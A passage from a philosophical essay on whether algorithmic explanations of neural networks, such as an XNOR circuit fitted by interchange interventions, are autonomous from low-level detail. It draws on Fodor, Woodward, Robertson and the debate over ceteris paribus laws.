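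The principle applies only imperfectly here. Smolensky adds that for most phenomena the approximate explanation will be the only one available, but this is false for a network we can run. We also need the lower-level description to justify using the XNOR circuit, because the limit of 1/199 on the circuit's reliability can't be expressed in the circuit's own terms. A defender of the circuit can reply that when both pairs are mismatched and the ratio is above that limit, the exact sizes of the differences have no further effect on the answer. Both points seem right insofar as the first concerns where the explanation applies and the second concerns what happens there.

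In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, the philosopher Stephen Stich draws a much harsher conclusion from the same hypothesis. He argues that if it is correct, symbolic theories are false and the symbols they describe do not exist. He compares the symbols to caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists took heat to be. Caloric theory supported a long and productive research programme, but the kinetic theory of heat made better predictions over a wider range without positing such a fluid.

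A theory's inaccuracy isn't enough to show that the things it describes don't exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that the planets he described don't exist. Stich therefore adds that a network contains nothing we could identify with a symbol. Suppose we retrain a network that answered yes to "Did the hippie touch the debutante?" until it answers no. Weights change throughout the network, and in general no stable group of units represents the proposition both before and after. Stich admits that it is a judgment call whether the old and new theories differ deeply enough to justify elimination.

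An alignment map bears on this extra ground. If swapping h1 and h2 changes the answer as the circuit predicts, B1 can be identified with something in the network, even if some of the circuit's other predictions are wrong. Such a case looks more like the planets than like caloric, provided the map is not so flexible that it would match B1 to something in any network.

### How much must the detail not matter?

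The argument's first premise requires that lower-level detail make no difference. One of the commentaries published with Smolensky's article questions why exactness should matter so much. It suggests that the important level is the one at which we find powerful generalisations, which need not be exact. The laws of molecular collisions may be more precise than the laws of gases, but the latter may still be the important ones for many purposes, especially if they still hold when the molecules' behaviour changes greatly.

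In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies offer a test that makes this idea precise for single causes. They are responding to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's argument that, if a brain state is sufficient for an action, the intention it realises is not also a cause of that action. They reply that a cause must make a difference to its effect. This means that the effect must be present in every relevantly similar situation where the cause is present, and absent in every one where the cause is absent.

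Suppose a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "A dose above 50 mg" fails the test for being the cause because 100 mg would not have worked, and "a dose of exactly 150 mg" fails because 200 mg would have worked.

When a high-level cause passes the test, List and Menzies call its relation to the effect realization-insensitive if the effect would still have occurred under some small changes in the low-level state that realizes the cause. They prove that this low-level state is then not a difference-making cause of the effect, which they take to support the high-level cause's autonomy. If every such change would have removed the effect, the relation is realization-sensitive, and both the high-level and low-level states are causes. Which case holds is an empirical question that has to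 be settled for each system.

The test gives different results for the two imperfect networks from the earlier sections. In the network with inputs between 0 and 1, suppose the first difference is 0.5 and the second is 1, so that the answer is yes. It would still be yes with a first difference of 0.49 or 0.51, but it would be no if the first pair matched. So "the first pair is mismatched" passes the test and "the first difference is exactly 0.5" does not, even though the circuit is inaccurate for other inputs. If the first difference is 0.0051, however, reducing it to 0.0050 changes the answer to no. The cause of the yes is then a difference of at least about 0.005, much like the minimum dose of the drug.

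Suppose both pairs are (0,0) in the defective network, where (1,1) counts as a mismatch. The answer is yes, but it would have been no if the first pair had been (1,1). So "the first pair matches" fails the test, while "the first pair is (0,0)" passes. List and Menzies describe a similar case, a pigeon trained to peck at crimson but no other shade of red. The target's being crimson, rather than its being red, causes the pigeon to peck.

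This verdict assumes that (1,1) is a relevantly similar alternative to (0,0). List and Menzies let context determine which alternatives are relevant, though they think the special sciences typically require a causal relation to hold across different physical realisations. If (1,1) hardly ever occurred, someone might dismiss it as far-fetched, and "the first pair matches" would then pass.

I do not think the weaker test defeats the argument, but it limits the argument's scope. List and Menzies ask what caused one particular output.

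However, the circuit is meant to explain a general pattern, and a defender of the argument can insist that such an explanation must hold for the whole pattern. On that reading, the circuit does not meet the first premise's requirement in either network, even though it correctly identifies the cause of most individual answers in one of them.

### Misfits that need no low-level correction

The second premise is false as it stands. Replacing the last gate repairs the AND circuit without mentioning any unit, and adding an arrow between existing high-level variables can repair some bypasses. Smolensky called a position of this sort revisionist, meaning that the symbolic account is wrong at present but will be exactly right after revision.

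The premise therefore has to be narrower. Given the high-level variables, lower-level detail makes a difference when the map merges states that have different effects, or when a bypass carries information that no high-level variable represents. Repairable faults can produce the same score, so the score alone cannot support the argument. A researcher has to examine the failures and show that no rule using the same variables would remove them.

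Geiger and colleagues discuss a patched circuit with the exception built into one of its variables. This repair is also in high-level terms, so it doesn't follow that the correction must be low-level. But when a network treats two different inputs as the same, it is natural to say that it misrepresents them. If the variable is defined to include the exception, the network computes it correctly and there is no error left to describe. Geiger and colleagues observe that talk of misrepresentation seems to require giving some less accurate abstractions priority over more accurate ones.

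### Four conclusions of rising strength

"The explanation is not autonomous" can mean several things, and the premises support only the weakest of them without help.

| Conclusion | What it needs beyond the narrowed premises | Question that tests this step |
|---|---|---|
| This explanation is not fully autonomous | Nothing | Do the laws of biology and economics have exceptions too, so that full autonomy is the wrong standard? |
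| This explanation is not autonomous at all | Autonomy is all or nothing | Can an explanation be partly autonomous? |
| No high-level explanation of this network is autonomous | Every other choice of variables and map fails as well | Does a poor fit count only against the abstraction that was tested? |
| High-level explanations of networks in general are not autonomous | Something common to networks makes all such explanations fail | Do failures in particular networks reveal a general obstacle? |

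The conclusions get stronger only if "autonomous" in the last two rows means autonomous to any degree. Many high-level explanations of a network could be largely autonomous even if none is fully autonomous.

The step from "not fully autonomous" to "not autonomous at all" assumes that there is nothing in between. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised*, complains that discussions of autonomy often make this assumption, so that anything short of full independence looks like merely apparent autonomy. Smolensky met a version of it in 1988, when one commentator took his article to define the eliminative position, on which symbolic accounts have no role, and another took it for a strong version of the implementation view. He called the underlying mistake the Extremist Fallacy and pointed to Newtonian mechanics, which is strictly false but still indispensable to explanation. If the laws of biology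 and economics have exceptions that only lower-level facts account for, an all-or-nothing standard would deny autonomy to those sciences as well as to the algorithm.

Showing that one explanation of a network fails, however precisely, does not show that every explanation of it fails. In the defective network, no change to the rules gives an exact fit while the variables and the map stay fixed. That result does not cover a map that keeps (0,0) and (1,1) apart. An opponent may answer that variables fine enough to fit would just be the units renamed. This may be true of some networks, but it is a further claim about them. Defenders of high-level explanation also have a problem, because appealing to untested maps is worth little if some map can always make some algorithm fit.

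The claim does not hold for all networks, because the XNOR circuit exactly fits the hand-built network with inputs of 0 and 1 under the permitted interventions. It would have to be restricted, perhaps to trained networks on tasks that people do by intuition. Smolensky's hypothesis has roughly that scope, but he offered it as the starting point of a research programme and expected a substantial empirical test to be at least a decade away. Stich, who drew the most drastic consequences from the hypothesis, called it a hopeful guess. Establishing it for today's networks would require either a result about what training produces or a long record of failures across many networks and many candidate algorithms.

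## Does it help that the laws of biology and economics also have exceptions?

Hardly any generalisation in biology, psychology or economics holds without exception. Prices usually rise when demand grows and supply doesn't, but perhaps not after a flood or in a panic. So an algorithm that describes a network imperfectly may be no worse than the explanations these sciences give. Smolensky replied in this way when he appealed to Newtonian mechanics. *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) is the earlier, classic source of this reply, and it explained how a law can have exceptions even if the physics beneath it has none.

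### How a law can fail while the physics holds

Fodor argued against the view that every special science reduces to physics. Suppose economics has a law that events of kind S1 bring about events of kind S2. To reduce it, we would have to match S1 with a single physical kind P1 and S2 with a single physical kind P2, and find a physical law that P1 events bring about P2 events. If the matches and the physical law have no exceptions, the economic law can't have any either. But real economic laws do have exceptions, so a reductionist would have to accept that either the matches or the laws of basic physics have them too. Fodor finds neither option attractive.

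Fodor's example is Gresham's law. When two kinds of money have the same face value but one is intrinsically worth more, people hoard the valuable kind and spend the other. People can make a monetary exchange by handing over strings of wampum, handing over dollar bills or signing a cheque. A physical description of all such exchanges would be a long list whose items have nothing interesting in common. So the economic kind S1 corresponds to a list of physical kinds, P1 or P2 or P3 and so on, and S2 corresponds to another list. Physical laws connect individual items on the two lists, but no physical law connects the lists as wholes.

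Suppose one item on the list for S1, P′, leads by physical law to something that isn't on the list for S2. When P′ occurs, S1 occurs but S2 doesn't follow, so the economic law has an exception even though every physical law has held.

Fodor expects higher-level laws to have exceptions all the time. People's behaviour will always include lapses that physiology can explain and that are of no interest to psychology. The lower-level science "explains away" such exceptions, and the higher-level law still stands. Physics, however, has no lower level to explain its exceptions, so any exceptions it has should be random.

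Fodor thinks scientists are right to keep money as a single kind and accept the exceptions. Dividing it into as many kinds as it has physical forms would remove the exceptions, but it would leave us with no generalisation about money, only an endless list of what happens in monetary system 1, monetary system 2 and so on.

### The same mechanism in a network

This account applies almost unchanged to the pair-comparing network. Suppose the inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1. Under the circuit's rule, two mismatched pairs lead to the answer yes. Countless combinations of differences count as "two mismatched pairs", and most of them lead to yes, but differences of 0.001 and 1 lead to no. Every unit still follows its own rule exactly in that case, so this combination corresponds to P′.

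The opponent of autonomy pointed out that the network's weights explain the circuit's failures. On Fodor's account, we should expect lower-level facts to explain the exceptions to any high-level law, so this can't be an objection by itself.

If we divide up the kinds in this circuit, however, by giving its variables a separate value for every size of difference, we get the one-line formula from the last section, which covers every case, rather than an endless list. When Fodor warned about lost generalisations, he assumed that the low-level states have nothing in common, which is true of shells and signatures. In this small network they are all points on one scale, so refusing to divide the kinds means missing a better generalisation. For a large trained network, the divided version might be nearly as long as the list of weights, and Fodor's warning would then apply, but somebody would have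 to show this for the network in question.

His account also puts no limit on how many exceptions a law may have. In the defective network, where (1,1) counts as a mismatch, half of the matching first pairs behave like P′. Even if an algorithm were wrong about nine inputs in ten, its errors could be called exceptions, and the weights would explain them all.

### What does "other things being equal" add?

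Philosophers usually mark a law that tolerates exceptions with the phrase *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal". *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts 1999) presents a dilemma about the phrase, taken from Marc Lange. The statement that prices rise when demand rises and supply stays constant is very probably false. We could add "unless there is a natural disaster" and "unless people suddenly become irrational", but we would never finish the list. If we write "unless something interferes" instead, we seem to be making only the trivial claim that prices will rise unless they don't.

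A claim about a network's algorithm can become trivial in the same way. "The network compares the two pairs, except when it does something else" is true of every network that takes two pairs as input.

Stephen Schiffer and Jerry Fodor argued about this in 1991, and *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws* (Fischer Servi, 2005) reconstructs their exchange. In a psychological law of this kind, a mental state A leads to a behaviour B, other things being equal. Many physical states can realise A. A completer for one of these physical states is a further condition that, together with that state, is sufficient for B. Earman and Roberts add that the completer must not be sufficient on its own. Schiffer considers the proposal that the law is true if every state that realises A has a completer. The law would then have content, and its exceptions would occur when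 the completer is missing.

Schiffer objects that some physical states that realise A may have no completer for B, perhaps because of how they are built. In that case the law is false, even if all the others have one. Fodor replies that a physical state counts as realising A only because of its role in many laws about A. If it has completers for enough of the other laws, its lack of one for this law is tolerable.

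Earman and Roberts report that Peter Mott found a problem with this reply. The silly law that thirsty people eat salt, other things being equal, also passes Fodor's test, because the brain states that realise thirst have completers for plenty of genuine laws about thirst. Silverberg repaired the test by also requiring that sufficiently many of the other states that realise A have completers for the law itself. Earman and Roberts find this version promising, but agree with Silverberg that "sufficiently many" may be as vague as "other things being equal".

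Even if the idea is vague, it gives clear results for the two imperfect networks. In the network with inputs between 0 and 1, suppose the first pair differs by 0.001. The circuit has two rules for a mismatched first pair. One is that the answer is yes if the second pair is also mismatched. This rule fails if the second difference is 1 but holds if it is 0.1, so a second difference of 0.1 is a completer. Every first difference, however small, has a completer, because a second difference of the same size is one. The other rule, that the answer is no if the second pair matches, holds for every size of first difference. So even tiny differences realise "mismatched" in Schiffer's sense as well as Fodor's.

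In the defective network, the activations for (1,1) supposedly realise "the first pair matches". The network should then answer yes if the second pair also matches and no if it doesn't, but it always does the opposite. No completer exists for either rule unless a researcher also overrides later units. By Fodor's test, these activations do not realise "matches", so it would be a mistake to call the failures exceptions to a sound law.

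### Exceptions with an independent explanation

In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed another way to give the hedge content. As Earman and Roberts summarise it, whenever the law's condition holds and the expected result doesn't, some fact must explain both the failure and something else that doesn't depend on the failure. (The law must also use respectable properties and have at least one actual case.) Requiring this independent explanation is meant to rule out excuses invented just for that failure.

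The exceptions in the network with inputs between 0 and 1 have an independent explanation of this sort. They occur because the last two weights have a size of 0.99 instead of 1. If the size were 1, the formula would be y = ReLU(|a − b| − (a + b)), where a and b are the sizes of the two differences. This is always 0, because |a − b| can't exceed a + b, so the network would always answer yes. The gap between 0.99 and 1 therefore causes the exceptions and also lets the network answer no. A size of 0.999 would limit the exceptions to cases where one difference is less than 1/1999 of the other, but any size that lets the network answer no would leave some exceptions.

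This is a good reason to treat those failures leniently, but Pietroski and Rey's requirement is too easy to meet in general. Earman and Roberts give the example of a law that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. Whenever a spherical body doesn't conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and the same structure explains some of its thermal properties. So the law meets the requirement, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Fischer Servi constructs a similar law that depression leads to cancer. Whenever it doesn't, some bodily state that prevents tumours from growing explains why, and that state also explains facts about blood vessels.

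This requirement is even easier to meet for a neural network. Consider the sound network with inputs of 0 and 1, and the absurd algorithm "answer yes if x1 is greater than x3". The rule is right on only half the inputs it applies to. It fails on (1,1,0,1), for example, where the network answers no. The zeros in h1 and h2 help explain that answer, and they also explain why k3 is 0. We could find an independent explanation like this for every other failure. A network researcher can always get one by printing the network's activations, whereas an economist who finds one for a failed prediction has learned something.

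Pietroski and Rey's account doesn't require the supposed cause to be relevant to the effect, and Earman and Roberts doubt that they could add this requirement without relying on the very notion of a ceteris paribus law that they want to explain. Researchers who can intervene on a network are better placed, because they can change the supposed cause and see whether the answer changes. Swapping h1 and h2 shows that the first comparison matters to the answer, but only if some of the swaps should change the output, unlike those between two Spanish-speaking cities in Li and colleagues' experiment.

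### Might the laws have no exceptions after all?

Rupert (2008), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws, Component Forces, and the Nature of Special-Science Properties*, denies that ceteris paribus laws have exceptions. Gravity pulls on a thrown ball even when other forces determine where the ball goes. Similarly, Rupert holds, wanting something always produces the same psychological influence, which combines with other influences to produce behaviour. A person who wants a drink may stay seated because another desire is stronger. They may also stay seated because of a brain haemorrhage. In that case the rule for combining psychological influences itself fails, since the physics of the brain rules out the behaviour the rule would otherwise produce. Rupert attributes both apparent exceptions to the law about wanting to how influences combine.

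We can look inside a network to check whether an influence was present but overruled, which is hard to do in psychology. Rupert's description fits the network with a bypass, in which a side unit reverses the answer if x1 and x2 are both 1. When the first pair matches, it always passes the sum 0 on to the second hidden layer, and the exception arises only when the side unit also affects the answer.

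Rupert's account doesn't fit the defective network, where (0,0) passes on 0 and (1,1) passes on 1, so "the first pair matches" has no constant influence. It also doesn't fit the network with inputs between 0 and 1, where a mismatched pair passes on the size of its difference. The account can therefore defend some imperfect algorithms by attributing their errors to something outside the rule under test, but we should measure whether the component influences are constant rather than assume it.

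### Autonomy of method or autonomy of fact?

Even if the hedge can be given enough content, the reply depends on what Fodor means by autonomy. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, complains that Fodor wavers between two views. On the methodological view, economists have their own concepts and evidence, and can establish a law without knowing how physics makes it true. On the metaphysical view, the world contains economic laws over and above the physical facts and laws.

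Loewer argues that Fodor ends up treating the autonomy of the special sciences as a claim about what exists. Fodor wrote that there are special sciences because of "the way the world is put together", not because of our limited access to it. He also liked to tell a story in which God chooses the laws of psychology and leaves the angels to find a physics that implements them.

Against this, Loewer imagines two worlds with exactly the same physical facts and laws, but Gresham's law is an additional, irreducible law in only one of them. The same people hoard the same gold in both. If it is true in one world that Germans in the 1920s would have kept spending gold had the government issued less paper money, it is true in the other too. Economists in the two worlds have the same evidence and make equally good predictions, and the additional law makes no difference to anything they could want to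 explain.

This seems right for networks too. Two networks with identical weights respond identically to every input and every swap, so the circuit fits both equally well under the same alignment map. It would be strange to say that only one of them *really* obeys the circuit.

But a defender of high-level explanation doesn't need additional laws. Woodward's requirement of conditional irrelevance is that the remaining details make no further difference. A network's weights determine whether this holds, but it is still a fact about the network and not just a convenience for researchers. Loewer likewise thinks the special sciences describe real aspects of a structure that physics generates, aspects that happen to be salient to us and open to investigation.

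Giving up the additional laws weakens the reply. Fodor could say that money is a genuine kind and that scientists should preserve it even if the laws about it sometimes fail. But if "the first pair matches" is only a pattern in what the weights do, its standing as a genuine kind depends on how well the pattern holds. The number and type of exceptions then matter more than Fodor's account suggests.

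### Do a network's exceptions come from the wrong place?

The textbook exceptions in the special sciences come from outside. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Minutis Rectis Laws*, gives the example of an equation for the growth of an animal population:

dn/dt = r·n·(1 − n/K).

Here n is the number of animals, r is the growth rate per animal when they don't compete for resources, and K is the largest population that the habitat can sustain. The equation fails during a cull, but ecologists don't regard this as a defect, because culls aren't part of what they are modelling. The exceptions in our networks, by contrast, come from the mechanism that the circuit is supposed to describe. Nothing interferes with the pair-comparing network when it gives the wrong answer for differences of 0.001 and 1.

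I don't think this difference weakens the reply much, because laws in the special sciences also have internal exceptions. Even without a cull, a population well below K can shrink if the animals are spread out in an unlucky way. The equation includes only the number of animals, and a few of their possible arrangements lead to decline. Similarly, it is physically possible for an ice cube in hot water to grow if the molecules start in one of a few very unusual states. Fenton-Glynn calls laws with such exceptions *minutis rectis* laws, which hold only if "the details are right", and argues that many laws of the special sciences have both internal and external exceptions. Fodor's P′ was also an internal exception, because it was an unusual way of being S1 that requires no interference.

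Internal exceptions require a different hedge, because "if nothing interferes" doesn't exclude them. They also undermine claims about what *would* happen under an intervention. If we had halved the population, the survivors might have ended up in one of the unlucky arrangements, so we can't say that growth per animal would certainly have risen. Fenton-Glynn proposes that we claim only that it would very probably have risen, and that we get the probability from a distribution over the low-level states. Interchange intervention accuracy is much like this probability, since researchers calculate it from a distribution over swaps in a network.

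In thermodynamics, the unusual molecular states are scattered so evenly that failure is about equally improbable at any temperature and pressure. An algorithm's failures can cluster, as they do in the defective network on inputs that begin with (1,1). In Li and colleagues' test of Gemma-2-2B, failures were concentrated at particular values of the tested variable, which was a group's position in a list. No single probability of failure applies throughout such a case, so the comparison with melting ice gives little support to the high-level explanation.

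### Is one network enough for a law?

Gresham's law applies to shells, coins, cheques and currencies that nobody has invented yet, whereas an algorithm may describe a single trained network. This difference weakens the reply more than the source of the exceptions does. Fodor tolerated exceptions because we would otherwise lose a generalisation over very different systems, and we lose less by giving up an algorithm that covers only one.

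How much less depends on whether the algorithm would still fit if the network changed. With inputs of 0 and 1, the XNOR circuit fits exactly if the last two weights have any size from 0 up to but not including 1, so it describes a family of networks. With inputs between 0 and 1, the exceptions grow quickly as the weights shrink. At a size of 0.5, the circuit is wrong about two mismatched pairs whenever one difference is less than a third of the other. At 0.99, the difference must be less than 1/199 of the other. The circuit is therefore a robust generalisation for inputs of 0 and 1, but a fragile one for inputs between them.

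Loewer considers whether Gresham's law would still hold if the fundamental laws of physics were different. Perhaps it would, but we can't change the physics to find out. We can change a network's weights, or train it again from a different random start, and see whether the same algorithm reappears. If it does, we have much more reason to treat it like a law. Until somebody has tried this, the comparison with economics makes the algorithm seem more lawlike than the evidence supports.

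But an explanation can be worth having even if it covers few systems. Earman and Roberts discuss a study by Paige of political activity among agricultural workers between 1948 and 1970. It found, roughly, that political activity in this population was associated with certain economic relations when other listed factors were held constant. They think such a claim can help explain particular events even if no law underlies it.

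A claim about one network can explain in the same way, but it has to include its own scope and error rate, as Paige's does. The fact that laws have exceptions too doesn't excuse the claim's exceptions.

### What if nobody is ignorant of the low level?

Unlike an economist, a network researcher has a complete low-level theory and can run it. One might think that we tolerate exceptions to high-level laws only because we lack such a theory, and should stop once we have one.

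Fodor remarks that even if brains were on the outside, where we could look at them, we would still need psychology to know what to look for. A neural network is much like such a brain, since researchers can look inside it, and they still look for algorithms there.

Loewer describes a demon who knows every physical state of the world and also which states count as bad money or as hoarding. Fodor and the philosopher Philip Kitcher hold that such a demon could predict that gold would disappear from circulation and still miss the general explanation. Loewer answers that, at least for laws without exceptions, the demon could find the generalisation by checking that every state that counts as bad money leads to hoarding. Geiger and colleagues were in the demon's position when they checked every input and every swap for a version of the pair-comparing network, because they knew all the low-level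 facts and could still find the algorithm among them.

But complete knowledge removes the excuse for a vague hedge. Earman and Roberts regard most ceteris paribus laws as unfinished work, in which a scientist has noticed that something is mostly right in a poorly defined range of circumstances and hopes to find a similar claim that is definite. They contrast these laws with "near-laws", which are strictly false but true or approximately true in nearly all of their intended applications, in a precise sense of "nearly all".

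Their clearest examples are the laws of thermodynamics. Physicists can say precisely what "nearly all" means there because they have a theory of the underlying molecules and a way to measure how much of the space of molecular states is abnormal. Here the low-level theory lets physicists state exactly how reliable the high-level law is, rather than competing with that law.

The pair-comparing circuit, with inputs between 0 and 1, is close to a near-law. It errs about once in 150 times when inputs are drawn evenly from that range, and we can state this rate without a qualifier like "other things being equal". We can calculate the rate only because we know the weights.

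Earman and Roberts also require that nobody can systematically produce failures by setting up a condition that can be described in the science's own terms. The circuit meets this requirement if its terms describe only whether the pairs match, not how much they differ. It does not meet the requirement for the defective network, because anyone can produce an error by setting the circuit's own inputs A1 and A2 to 1.

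So being able to run the low-level computation gives us evidence for good high-level algorithms and against bad ones. It weakens the appeal to exceptions in biology and economics only if that appeal stops at "every science has exceptions."

### What the comparison can and cannot establish

The comparison defeats the simplest version of the argument against autonomy. Sciences whose explanations we accept normally have exceptions that only lower-level facts can explain, and Fodor explains how these exceptions arise even when no lower-level law fails. Someone who rejects an algorithm only because it has such exceptions would have to reject the population equation too.

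The exceptions to the laws of biology and economics don't justify excusing the failures of a particular algorithm. In Li and colleagues' experiment with "(P and Q) or R", the hypothesis that the site carried the final answer failed 22% of the time. A researcher might have put these failures down to the exceptions that every high-level law has, but the hypothesis that the site carried only R is just as high-level and just as simple, and it explains them. An economist who found such a rival to Gresham's law would drop the law rather than call its failures exceptions.

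## Can an explanation be partly autonomous?

An algorithm that goes wrong on one input in a hundred seems less dependent on low-level detail than one that goes wrong on half of them. The argument against autonomy does not account for this difference, because it moves from "not fully autonomous" to "not autonomous at all". Philosophers have developed two accounts on which autonomy comes in degrees, and that step would be invalid on either. But on both accounts, defenders of high-level explanation would find it hard to maintain that an explanation with exceptions is as good as the low-level explanation of the same behaviour.

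### Details that matter only sometimes

Strict conditional irrelevance allows no exceptions, so Woodward also suggests two weaker conditions. One lets the details matter for a few exceptional values. The other lets them matter outside a certain range, provided the range is large and includes the values most likely to occur. When either condition holds, scientists usually give the high-level explanation by itself. Woodward thinks this practice reflects a fact about the world, that the details hardly ever matter, and is not just a convenience.

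He cites the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who describe a simple computer model that produces realistic fluid flow almost regardless of how programmers handle the fluid's particles. If such details always mattered, physicists would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer, a predicament Goldenfeld and Kadanoff call "model chaos". People would then badly need a simple explanation, but none would exist. So human need alone can't account for the success of high-level explanations.

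The condition about ranges fits the pair-comparing network with inputs between 0 and 1, which departs from the circuit only when one difference is far larger than the other. But these exceptions, about one input in 150, are far more common than in Woodward's gas example, where the abnormal molecular states have measure zero.

The condition about exceptional values holds for the defective network, which treats the matching pair (1,1) as a mismatch, but only if (1,1) is rare. If all inputs are equally likely, half of the matching pairs are (1,1), and neither condition holds. The circuit's autonomy therefore depends on which inputs the network receives. If users began to submit (1,1) more often, the circuit would become a worse explanation of the network's answers even though the network's weights had not changed.

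### Robertson's generalised autonomy

The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, presumably applies to migrating wildebeest, yet ecologists make good progress without it. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, asks how this is possible. Ecology can't be fully autonomous, because matter wouldn't be stable if it weren't quantum. But if its autonomy were merely apparent, the success of ecologists who ignore quantum mechanics would look like luck. Robertson rejects the choice between full and merely apparent autonomy, and extends Woodward's idea to laws and to how systems change over time.

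Let B be the fact that the water in a kettle is at 100°C, A the fact that it boils, and b the exact motion of the molecules that gives the water this temperature. Generalised autonomy has two conditions:

P(A|b) > P(A)

P(A|B&b) = P(A|B)

Under the first condition, the molecular motion makes boiling more likely. Under the second, it makes no further difference to the probability once we know the temperature. The approximate version of the second condition replaces "=" with "≈".

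The probability in the second condition can be less than 1. Some smokers with every risk factor never develop cancer, and if the remaining variation is truly random, no microscopic fact would improve the prediction. But in a network without built-in randomness, the activations determine the output, so P(A|B&b) is always 0 or 1. The condition then holds exactly only if B also determines the output.

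A deviant microstate is a low-level state that realises B but doesn't lead to A in the usual way. Robertson finds examples in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid at a constant speed, so we can predict its later position from its current one without following individual cells. But debris may drift into its path and destroy it. A grid state with such debris is a deviant microstate, because the glider starts in the usual position but never reaches the predicted one.

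Robertson would restore exactness by stating background conditions. Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it enters a material, applies only to materials with the same properties in every direction. Some equations of statistical mechanics hold only for a limited time, and only if the starting state has no finely balanced correlations. For the glider, the condition is that no debris comes near it. For the defective network, the condition is that the activations of h1, h2 and h5 don't come from the pair (1,1). The circuit then fits exactly.

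Robertson holds that the approximation is merely an epistemic problem because such conditions could in principle be discovered. This seems too generous, since even someone who knows exactly when the defective network departs from the circuit must still check for (1,1) before relying on the circuit. The details are irrelevant only where the condition holds.

Without some limit on background conditions, we could also make any algorithm exact by excluding every case in which it fails. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, illustrates the problem with an explanation that says a pigeon pecked because it was in one of the complete circumstances in which it would peck. This explanation covers every possibility and holds however the background changes, but it is nearly empty. The equivalent for a network is a variable that records whether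 the network is in a state that leads to the answer "yes". Given this variable, all other details are irrelevant to the answer, but the variable explains nothing. A background condition is therefore useful only if it excludes few cases and we can describe those cases without mentioning the failure.

### Autonomy of what, and from what?

Robertson calls generalised autonomy partial in three respects. First, high-level facts still depend on the low level. A glider's position, for example, is compatible with many arrangements of cells but not all. Second, deviant microstates may limit autonomy to certain circumstances or periods of time. Third, autonomy belongs to particular facts rather than whole theories. Evolutionary biology can explain, without mentioning quantum mechanics, why European robins migrate, but an explanation of how they navigate has to mention it.

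The last point matters most for networks, because it means we should assess the claims in an algorithmic explanation one by one. In the defective network, the circuit is exactly right about mismatched first pairs. If the first pair is mismatched, the answer depends only on whether the second pair matches, whichever of h1 and h2 is active. For matching first pairs, the circuit is right about (0,0) and wrong about (1,1). Calling the whole circuit half autonomous would therefore be misleading, since the part about mismatched first pairs is fully autonomous and the part about matching first pairs isn't.

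Autonomy is also always autonomy from some particular detail. Robertson compares it to a region that governs itself but depends on the national government for money or trade agreements. Given the circuit's variables, the defective network's answer is autonomous from the difference between h1 and h2, but not from h5.

Robertson also distinguishes between being autonomous from a system's exact state and being autonomous from the laws that govern that state. In a neural network, the activations correspond to the state and the weights to the laws. An exact abstraction guarantees autonomy only from the activations. For inputs of 0 and 1, the XNOR circuit also has some autonomy from the weights, because it fits a family of networks with different final weights.

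### Putting a number on the degree

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, measure how much uncertainty about an effect remains after somebody sets its cause to a known value. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty and a certain outcome has 0. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the uncertainty is

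H = −Σ p·log2(p).

We can use this quantity to give the circuit a degree of autonomy. Let S be the state of units h1 to h5 in the defective network. Once we know B1 and B2, the further information that S provides about the answer is

H(answer | B1, B2) − H(answer | S).

This difference is 0 when the details in S are conditionally irrelevant.

Suppose we set both groups of units by interchange interventions, with the sources drawn at random from all inputs. (On ordinary runs, the circuit's own input variables A1 and A2 would show whether the first pair was (1,1).) S determines the answer, so the second term is 0. When B1 is "different", B1 and B2 also determine the answer. When B1 is "same", which happens half the time, the activations are equally likely to come from (0,0) and (1,1), and these lead to opposite answers. This leaves one bit of uncertainty in half the cases, or 0.5 bits on average.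 Yes and no are equally likely overall, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and the circuit's variables remove half of it.

Now suppose that (1,1) makes up only 1% of all first pairs and 2% of matching ones. The remaining uncertainty is 0.14 bits when the first pair matches and about 0.07 bits on average, so the circuit's variables provide 93% of the information about the answer.

| | All inputs equally likely | (1,1) in 1% of inputs |
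|---|---|---|
| Information that S adds, on average | 0.5 of 1 bit | 0.07 of 1 bit |
| Information that S adds when the first pair is mismatched | 0 | 0 |
| Information that S adds when the first pair matches | 1 bit | 0.14 bits |
| Proportionality of B1 and B2 to the answer | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Proportionality of S to the answer | 0.29 | 0.33 |

These figures are only an illustration, because the network as a whole has no single degree of autonomy. The figures depend on the distribution of inputs, as the two columns show, and on which output we want to explain. If we want to explain the activation of k4, which adds up h3 and h4, instead of the network's answer, S adds nothing because B2 already determines that activation. For k3, which adds up h1, h2 and h5, S adds 0.5 of 0.81 bits when all inputs are equally likely.

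The measure distinguishes two faults that both give an interchange intervention accuracy of 75% with uniform inputs. In the first, the defective network merges states. In the second, the AND circuit used to explain the sound network has the wrong final gate. S adds 0 bits in the second case because B1 and B2 determine the sound network's answer.

The last two rows of the table show Gebharter and Eronen's measure of proportionality, which is the extent to which a cause includes all the detail relevant to its effect and nothing else. They divide the information that cause and effect share by the total information in both. When (1,1) is rare, B1 and B2 still leave out something relevant, but they are more proportional to the answer than the activations are because they also leave out the irrelevant difference between the pairs (1,0) and (0,1). Gebharter and Eronen conclude that proportionality,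 which is often used to argue for high-level causes, has no bearing on whether those causes are autonomous.

### No worse, or slightly worse?

When conditional irrelevance is exact, Woodward claims only that the high-level explanation is no worse than the low-level one. When the fit is imperfect, even this claim seems to fail. Woodward holds that, other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that more fully represents how the outcome depends on its causes. The defective network's answer depends on h5, which the circuit leaves out.

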